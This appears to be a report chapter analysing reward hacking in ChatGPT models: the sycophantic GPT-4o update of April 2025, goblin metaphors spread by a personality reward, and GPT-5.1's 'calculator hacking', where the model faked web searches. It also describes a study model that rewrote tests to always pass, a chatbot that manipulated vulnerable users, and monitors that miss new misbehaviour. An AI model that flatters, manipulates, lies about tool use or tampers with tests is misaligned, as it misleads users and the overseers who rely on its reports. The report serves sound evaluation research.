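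Jiang and colleagues found more direct evidence of a similar problem. For 4,226 replies, changing the one sentence about the customer changed whether the reply was exploitative. On these replies, a classifier that saw only the reply could do no better than chance, while one that also saw the customer's message was right 96 per cent of the time. General-purpose language models graded poorly even with both texts. On a balanced set of sales replies, the best of them distinguished exploitative replies from others with an average accuracy of 62 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the best classifier trained for the task.

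To test a chatbot like the one in the 2024 experiment, a tester could write 50 ordinary requests for help and send each one twice, once with notes describing an independent user and once with notes describing a dependent user. All 50 pairs would test for the exploit, whereas 50 random users would include only one vulnerable user on average. But this works only if the tester thinks of the right trait, so the same pairs would miss a chatbot that had learned to target, for example, people who like red.

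Developers who sample the training prompts don't have to guess which users the chatbot treats differently. Whether the cue is dependence or a favourite colour, a large enough random sample is very likely to include it. The prompts must keep their background notes, because removing the notes to simplify the test or protect privacy would also remove the cue. The grader must judge whether the advice is good for the user, not whether the user would like it. An outside auditor without access to the training prompts can't run this test and still has to guess.

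## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to include ratings from users. The resulting version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. It had done well in formal tests before release, and the only warning came from employees who had talked to it and felt that something was wrong.

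### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's fullest account, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old model back by 29 April and that paying users would get it later that day.

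OpenAI writes that the update flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

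The flattery came from the model's training, although the system prompt had looked like the obvious cause. Willison (2025) showed that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed that the old wording was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback.

The earlier model also had some of this problem. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report republished in The Star, describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, a month before the update. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

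### A new signal in the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

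A signal can lose influence without any change to its own scores. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) × primary signal + w × thumbs signal

where w is the weight on the thumbs. On a question about a business plan, let the primary signal favour a frank answer by 0.2 points and the thumbs signal favour a flattering one by 0.3. Flattery then earns more once w exceeds 40 per cent. On a question about a family quarrel, where frankness is harder to score, the primary signal might favour the frank answer by only 0.05 points. Flattery then wins once w exceeds about 14 per cent. With w at 20 per cent, training would favour frankness about the business plan and flattery about the quarrel.

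In the same invented example, two changes that each moved a tenth of the weight to signals that favour flattery would together pass 14 per cent, though neither would alone. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them into one model, and this update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

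OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted the reward signals, what the primary signal measured, or how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company trained a reward model to predict those ratings. This is plausible because reinforcement learning has to score newly written answers that no user has rated. If so, the policy probably exploited a learned reward, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which fits either a reward model that predicted ratings poorly or one that accurately predicted what users approve of in the moment.

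### Four kinds of test

OpenAI's review before release had four main parts:

| Test | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's principles | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
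| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No result published, but they did not block the release |
| Small A/B tests | Users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process.

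The safety evaluations mainly tested whether the model would refuse malicious users who asked for something harmful. A user who wants praise for a bad decision is a different case, because they may not be asking for anything forbidden. OpenAI also had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used them mostly to track progress, and a poor result would not necessarily have stopped a launch.

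A dedicated test for sycophancy could have been small. In a study of Claude that Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, including 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. At a rate of 9 per cent, a test of 50 guidance conversations would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one sycophantic conversation, while a test of 50 coding problems might well include none.

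A developer has to detect an increase in sycophancy, not just its presence, because the previous model was probably sycophantic at times too. If an update doubled the rate from 9 to 18 per cent, the developer would need about 220 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. If it doubled the rate on relationship questions from 25 to 50 per cent, about 55 with each version would be enough. OpenAI has published no rate for the April update, so nobody outside the company can calculate how large its test needed to be.

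### Approval as both target and test

An A/B test gives the new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old version. OpenAI judged the April update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. Any bias in those ratings would therefore have affected both the training and the test. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, for example, training encourages it and the test results improve. OpenAI does not make this argument, and says only that the A/B tests lacked the right signals.

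Collecting more ratings would have made the mistake worse by making the developer more confident in it. Suppose 80 per cent of ratings for the old version are thumbs-up, and 82 per cent for the new one. With 1,000 ratings of each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the gain might be chance. With 100,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.18 points, and the developer can be almost certain that users prefer the new version. But the developer still can't tell from the ratings whether the new version's answers are better or just more flattering.

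Flattery could raise measures of user preference and usage as well as thumbs-up ratings. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. With a thumbs button, the same person always does both. A separate rater who did not write the business plan in a prompt has less reason to enjoy an answer that calls it brilliant.

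User feedback did help expose the problem after the release. OpenAI lists it among the signals it monitored that weekend but doesn't say whether the share of thumbs-up ratings fell. Unlike a rating, a written complaint can explain what is wrong with an answer. So including more users in the A/B test might have helped if someone had read their comments or conversations, but not if OpenAI had only counted their ratings.

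Developers can reuse the conversations from an A/B test for a different test. For its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI measured how many answers in a random sample from early A/B tests were sycophantic. It could have done the same in April without adding users, but it would have needed a grader that looked for something other than approval.

### What the expert testers noticed

In OpenAI's spot checks, which it informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff spend considerable time talking to each new model. They know the Model Spec well but also use their own judgement, and they can notice faults that nobody has written a test for. In April, some were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

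OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, even though the evaluations and A/B tests looked good. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Spot checks produce no rate and have no agreed threshold, and Lambert points out that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down. If testers object to every release, their objections carry little information. OpenAI has not published how many testers raised concerns about this update, or how often they had raised concerns about updates that turned out well.

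The A/B result deserved less weight than it got. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers raise concerns about 80 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Their concern raises the probability of a fault from 10 to about 31 per cent. A favourable A/B result should lower that probability only if faulty updates are less likely than sound ones to get one, but updates that flatter users may be more likely to get one.

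A probability of 31 per cent would justify a day of further testing, though not abandoning an update. Testers could have turned their vague impression into a small targeted evaluation by writing down the exchanges that bothered them, sending the same prompts to the old and new versions, and asking colleagues to compare the answers without knowing which version had produced each.

### Where to put the blame

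OpenAI mainly blames its offline evaluations, which it says were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, but it also accepts that it should have listened to its testers. Lambert puts more emphasis on the decision to release the update. He argues that researchers make progress by improving measurable scores, and that with hundreds of scores available, they can easily believe these cover everything important. He rejects the idea that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the backlash, though he says this suspicion is common among respected people in the field.

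Other critics object to the training target. Emmett Shear, who led OpenAI for a few days in 2023, argued that reward signals should not come from users, because a model that exploits user metrics learns to manipulate people, which is worse than getting wrong answers accepted on a mathematics test. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) also said that fully fixing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train models.

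The missing test best explains how the fault reached users, because even a modest sycophancy evaluation would probably have given the testers a number to cite. It does not explain how the fault arose. Removing the thumbs signal might have prevented this shift, but the emails from March suggest that some sycophancy would have remained. A sycophancy evaluation also would not catch the next unwanted trait that users reward. The experiments with simulated users had already shown in 2024 that a chatbot could pass sycophancy benchmarks while manipulating the few users who rewarded it.

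### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some models before release, test better whether models follow the Model Spec, and announce the known limitations of each update. OpenAI had earlier said it would revise its use of feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

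OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report for that model, gave the first detailed results on sycophancy. One test used fixed conversations that resembled real use and could provoke a sycophantic answer. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

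OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as one of its rewards, and the report does not make clear whether a separate grader scored the new test. If the same grader scored both the training and the test, the test could share the reward's errors, as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had.

Later reports shifted to related harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, but has no sycophancy score. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) don't include one either. Both describe long conversations with simulated users that change in response to the model's answers, and the GPT-5.4 card also describes a pilot test that replayed real conversations.

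OpenAI may have kept testing without publishing a score. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, Silberling (2026) noted in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that this was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. OpenAI has also built evaluations that cover the whole Model Spec, including personality and tone, and reports overall compliance of 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 84 per cent for GPT-5.3 Instant. But an overall rate can rise while one behaviour gets worse. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a behaviour named in a document like the Model Spec has its own evaluation.

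Commercial pressure to please users also remains. According to the New York Times report, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

OpenAI's tests have since disagreed again, but this time the formal evaluation pointed to a problem and the online data did not. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the new model GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in conversations with simulated users, while online experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI released the model and said that it would investigate the difference. The online experiments counted undesirable answers rather than user approval,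 which the thumbs ratings had measured in April 2025. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 report that such answers are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that these measurements have wide error bars, so testing with more users would have helped.

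## The goblin metaphors that came from one ChatGPT personality

In April 2025, ChatGPT's flattery drew complaints within a weekend. Later that year, ChatGPT developed a milder habit of comparing things to goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI took months to trace to a reward meant for one optional personality. That personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses.

### A rare word becomes less rare

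OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

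These figures did not look especially alarming at the time, and no evaluation score had collapsed or training metric spiked. A rare word that becomes almost three times as common may still be rare, and one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. The problem was the repetition across answers, which nobody could see by reading only one.

The habit became obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* reports goblins or gremlins in over half of its author's conversations. One included a warning that something "turns into legal goblins fast". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes another answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins". When OpenAI's employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, they noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex that banned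 talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

### From user traffic to the reward

To find the source, OpenAI first grouped real ChatGPT responses by the personality the user had chosen. Each personality has its own system prompt. In the one for "Nerdy", OpenAI told the model to be a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". If the model had simply copied a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread fairly evenly across personalities.

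Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so they had about 26.7 times the average number of mentions per response (66.7/2.5). All other responses had about 0.34 times the average (33.3/97.5). A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

The Nerdy prompt partly explained this, since it called for playful language. But goblins had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. OpenAI used Codex to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Comparing within a task matters because answers to a question about fantasy games might mention goblins and score highly for unrelated reasons.

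The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score answers with creature words higher than those without them. Algorithms such as GRPO compare answers to the same task, so even a small advantage can make a word more common if that advantage recurs often enough.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If the reward had no tendency to favour these words and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favour them about 1 per cent of the time. The comparison is weaker evidence that the words themselves earned the extra reward, because playful answers might score higher and also mention goblins more often. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same answers again would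 separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins also appeared without the prompt, the company tracked mentions during training with and without it, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same factor. For example, if mentions became ten times as common with the prompt, they would have become about ten times as common without it.

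Later training could then reinforce the habit, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its answers may also become training examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

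Goblin mentions grew less evenly across personalities in the released models than in training. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart of the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881 per cent under Nerdy, 737 per cent under Quirky, 265 per cent under Friendly and 64 per cent under the default personality. They fell under Efficient and Professional. These differences are hard to reconcile with the nearly equal growth in training. One measurement covers a training run and the other covers two released models, but OpenAI does not explain the gap.

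GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that goblin metaphors had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. For later training, the company removed the faulty reward and filtered out examples with creature words.

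The case prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to study in the laboratory when such habits spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. When the training prompt described a distinctive persona, the models rarely mentioned goblins under other prompts. Averaged over three such training prompts, they did so in 63.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 0.4 per cent under others. The prompt for one persona that mostly confined the habit used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. One model trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under others.

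The study suggests that earlier training may explain why OpenAI's goblin metaphors spread beyond a personality as distinctive as Nerdy. After goblin training without any system prompt, models mentioned goblins in 46.4 per cent of answers under the other prompts tested. Further training under a persona raised this to 68.0 per cent, although the same persona training on a fresh model had barely affected answers under other prompts. If OpenAI's fine-tuning data had already made goblins slightly more common in general, later Nerdy training might have spread them further. This explanation remains tentative because the study's models learned from examples instead of a reward.

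Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment in which a flawed program graded solutions to coding problems. The model was trained with an expert programmer prompt and learned to replace the test with one that always passed. It cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade reward hacking. The researchers then added a KL penalty on changes to how the model behaved when it had no system prompt. This cut cheating to at most 0.2 per cent under all four prompts they tested, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy.

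In theory, the best policy under KL-penalised training exploits an error only on the prompts where the error occurs. OpenAI's goblins and the coding experiment show that exploits can spread to other prompts in real training. The chatbot that manipulated 2 per cent of its simulated users largely confined its exploit to them, but the other 98 per cent had penalised the same behaviour. The rewards for ChatGPT's other personalities probably penalised a stray goblin only slightly. A harmless exploit may spread more easily than a harmful one because less of the training penalises it.

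### A verbal tic as reward hacking

OpenAI never calls the goblin metaphors reward hacking, and there is a reasonable case against the term. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, and a goblin metaphor is playful. This reward didn't apply outside the Nerdy personality, so the goblin metaphors that appeared there were a side effect of training.

Within the Nerdy personality, though, the case fits the definition of reward hacking. OpenAI wanted a personality and unknowingly gave especially high rewards for one kind of metaphor, which the model then overused. The first goblin metaphor may have served the purpose of the reward, but repeating the joke in answer after answer did not. The lack of serious harm makes a response less urgent, but the mechanism is the same as in more serious cases.

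It is less certain whether the reward was learned. A reward model or an LLM judge probably produced the score, because a fixed rule could hardly judge whether an answer sounds like a nerdy mentor. Mother Jones writes that human evaluators ranked the answers, but OpenAI's account does not say so. OpenAI also does not say how strongly the reward favored creature words or how much weight the reward had in training.

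The most important omission is the absolute rate. A rise of 175 per cent could take a word from one answer in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from one in 100 to 2.75 in 100. The published shares allow a rough upper limit if we assume that Nerdy responses averaged no more than one "goblin" each. They would then have contributed at most 2.5 mentions per 100 ChatGPT responses. That was two thirds of the total, so the overall rate was at most 3.75 per 100, and the rate outside Nerdy was at most about 1.3 per 100. Someone who saw these creatures in over half of their conversations was therefore probably using Nerdy, having long conversations, or seeing the creatures far more often than most people did.

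### Testing each product setting

A random sample of 100 responses would include two or three Nerdy responses on average, and none about 8 per cent of the time. If goblins were mentioned once per 1,000 responses overall, with no more than one mention in any response, a random sample of 100 would have a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one mention, compared with 93 per cent for a sample of 100 Nerdy responses. Getting 100 Nerdy responses by random sampling would take about 4,000 responses.

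A developer can avoid this by running the same prompts under every personality. Testing one hundred prompts under the six personalities in OpenAI's chart would require only 600 answers. Testing every combination with product, language and memory settings would soon become unmanageable, so a developer should start with the settings that have their own reward. The developer knows which settings these are, although outsiders don't.

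The prompts also have to resemble ordinary use. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a small test run just before OpenAI published its explanation. Several GPT models received a few short prompts, ten times each, with no system prompt and with the one from Codex. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned a goblin when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The older GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" more often than GPT-5.5 in two word games, so the test ranked the versions in the wrong order for goblin use.

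The author took the results as evidence against a training artefact, but a request to name a creature does not test ChatGPT's habit of using goblins as metaphors for things such as legal problems and dirty ovens. The Codex prompt also contained the instruction against goblins. Even without these problems, ten clean answers to one prompt are compatible with a rate of up to 26 per cent on that prompt. The same post quotes Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Arena had plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models in its much larger traffic and confirmed the trend.

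### Comparing word frequencies between versions

Arena's plot compared versions, which showed a fortyfold rise since GPT-5.2 that needed an explanation. Someone who read only the new model's Nerdy answers might have thought the goblins were part of the personality. At the invented rate of one mention per 1,000 responses overall, 300 Nerdy answers from each version would contain about eight mentions for GPT-5.4 and probably none for GPT-5.2.

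Across all traffic, the change is harder to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 175 per cent rise at the usual significance level, a developer needs enough answers to expect about nine mentions of the word from the old version and 25 from the new. If the old version used the word once in 10,000 answers, the developer needs about 90,000 answers from each version. A company with ChatGPT's traffic can easily search that many answers for the word, but no test read by hand is that large.

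This calculation assumes that someone already thought to check for goblins, as OpenAI's safety researcher did. A program can instead count every word and list those whose frequency changed most. Testing 10,000 words at the usual 5% threshold, however, would produce about 500 false alarms. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely requires nearly four times as many answers.

Other researchers have used such comparisons to find changes that nobody had announced. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One method had a language model describe how their answers differed, and the other compared features extracted by a separate neural network. Both suggested that the newer version used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.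 *BehaviorBox* (2025) tested suspected differences in vocabulary between two models by counting particular words in 500 long answers from each.

A model whose known tics are filtered out still needs to be checked for new ones. Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* reports that the marketing firm Graphite had models rewrite 10,000 human articles from summaries and compared the wording. Claude Opus 5.5 used 99 per cent fewer em dashes than Opus 5, but wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as people did. Graphite's Greg Druck said each version loses some tics and gains others, leaving the total roughly unchanged.

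Evaluators should also break the counts down by situation. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that models swear mostly when they are stuck, so a count over easy tasks could miss the change. Word counts are also of little use for detecting an exploit that has no distinctive vocabulary. The chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users could have done so in the same words it used to encourage healthy habits.

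## Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 and tests built from real conversations

GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version of GPT-5.1 that reasons before it answers, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. Counting unusual words could expose the goblins that arrived with the same model, but not this exploit. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers published a way of testing new models on real conversations and reported that it would have revealed the exploit before release.

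### A search that was really a sum

A chatbot with a browser tool can send a query, read the result and use it in an answer. Suppose a user asks whether a railway line is open this week. A model that hacks the tool might use it to calculate a trivial sum, then answer from memory as though it had looked this up. The answer may even be right, so a reader would need the record of what the model sent to the tool to detect the hack.

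Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, classify calculator hacking as a new form of reward hacking, so something in training presumably rewarded it. They do not describe the reward or say whether a trained model or a fixed rule computed it. Either could have rewarded the behaviour by mistake. A rule that gives credit for every use of the browser would reward a sum as much as a search, and so would an LLM judge that doesn't look at what the model sent. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which hints at another advantage, since a sum has no web pages to cite.

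OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 as the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. That would put it above 322 cases per 100,000 answers, the rate for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking then fell to 11.0 per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.2 and rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4.

Some of OpenAI's purpose-built tests for deception poorly reflected real use at the time. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Thinking with its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of deceptive answers in real traffic fell from 7.7 to 1.6 per cent. But it barely changed on a test in which every browser call returned an error, from 9.4 to 9.1 per cent, and it rose from 17.6 to 25.6 per cent on impossible coding tasks. A developer with only those two tests would have missed the large improvement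 in real use. On a test built from the kinds of real prompts that had previously drawn deceptive answers, the share fell from 11.8 to 5.4 per cent.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and Carroll, who had led the 2024 experiment with simulated users, also worked on the new method, which the team calls Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
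2. The new model writes the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour, and its share of the answers becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader examines real answers from the new model, and the researchers compare the rates with the forecast.

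The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine covered forms of deception.

Randomly sampling ordinary conversations, like randomly sampling training prompts, lets testers look for exploits without guessing what triggers them. They can find an exploit even if the old model didn't show it, because the replay keeps the user's messages and replaces only the last answer with one from the new model.

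The sample left out business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The test would therefore have missed an exploit that appeared only when people uploaded spreadsheets.

### How many conversations a test needs

At GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 per 100,000, even a random test of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no calculator hacking:

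| Conversations | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 35 | almost 0 |

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 8,500 conversations to cut the risk of a miss to 5 per cent. The exploit would have been easier to detect in GPT-5.1. If it occurred in at least 322 of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would have missed it at most about 4 per cent of the time.

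Measuring the rate takes far more data than finding one case. Ten thousand conversations contain 3.5 cases on average, but one sample of that size could easily contain one or six. An estimate with a standard error of 10 per cent requires about 100 cases, or about 284,000 conversations. A developer would need about 57,000 conversations from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 11.0 to 35.2 cases per 100,000 at the usual significance level. No team can read that many, so the method depends on automated graders.

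### Finding an exploit that was already known

Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release after they already knew about calculator hacking, and their automated audit identified it. OpenAI had not caught the exploit this way in 2025. The simulation is a weaker test than a blind search, and it covers only one exploit, which was unusually common. The researchers call the result limited evidence. They had no other case to test because they know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

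For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 2.9 answers per 100,000. An audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at exactly that rate would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This inference depends on the audit detecting every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

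Later work on coding agents suggests that this assumption is optimistic. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), researchers simulated unknown misbehaviour by removing a known category from a monitor's instructions and running it again. Of the cases the monitor had originally rated 3 on a severity scale of 0 to 4, 95 per cent still scored at least 2, but fewer than half were rated 3 again. Staff mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss a new exploit even when the monitor detects something odd about it.

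### Forecasts against two simpler methods

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two alternatives. One was a set of challenging prompts that OpenAI already uses in launch decisions, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was the assumption that a new model misbehaves at the same rate as the last one.

Simulation did better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in seven. Three of the five cases that account for this difference concern extremist content. No model failed the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change each time, while the real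 rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

Simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be chance. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI stresses the result for the 11 categories because large changes matter most for a launch. However, selecting those categories puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, since it is bound to be wrong there, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be.

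The forecasts for individual behaviours ranged from excellent to useless. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
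| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer who relied on the simulation would have known that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often, but not that it would encourage unhealthy attachment more than twice as often. Across all the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and forecast and real rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by telling common problems from rare ones.

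The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not made entirely in advance. The researchers registered one set before the release, improved their software, and registered a second set about six weeks later, one day before they looked at the real rates. They then corrected two errors they found in the figures for the simpler methods. Both corrections weakened the case for simulation, and they do not present the final comparison with the challenging prompts as a formal confirmation.

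### Why the replay missed calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the exploit that the method had caught in GPT-5.1. The real rate in GPT-5.4 was about 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been closer, too low by a factor of about three. Chance can't explain the gap between the forecast and the real rate. If the simulation replayed around 200,000 conversations, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about three cases, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

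The error could have come from differences between the old and new conversations, or from differences between the replay and the live product. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that the prompts matched real use and any remaining error came from the replay. Using older conversations accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. For calculator hacking, that leaves a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about eight, so even on GPT-5.4's own conversations the replay must have shown no more than about an eighth of the real rate.

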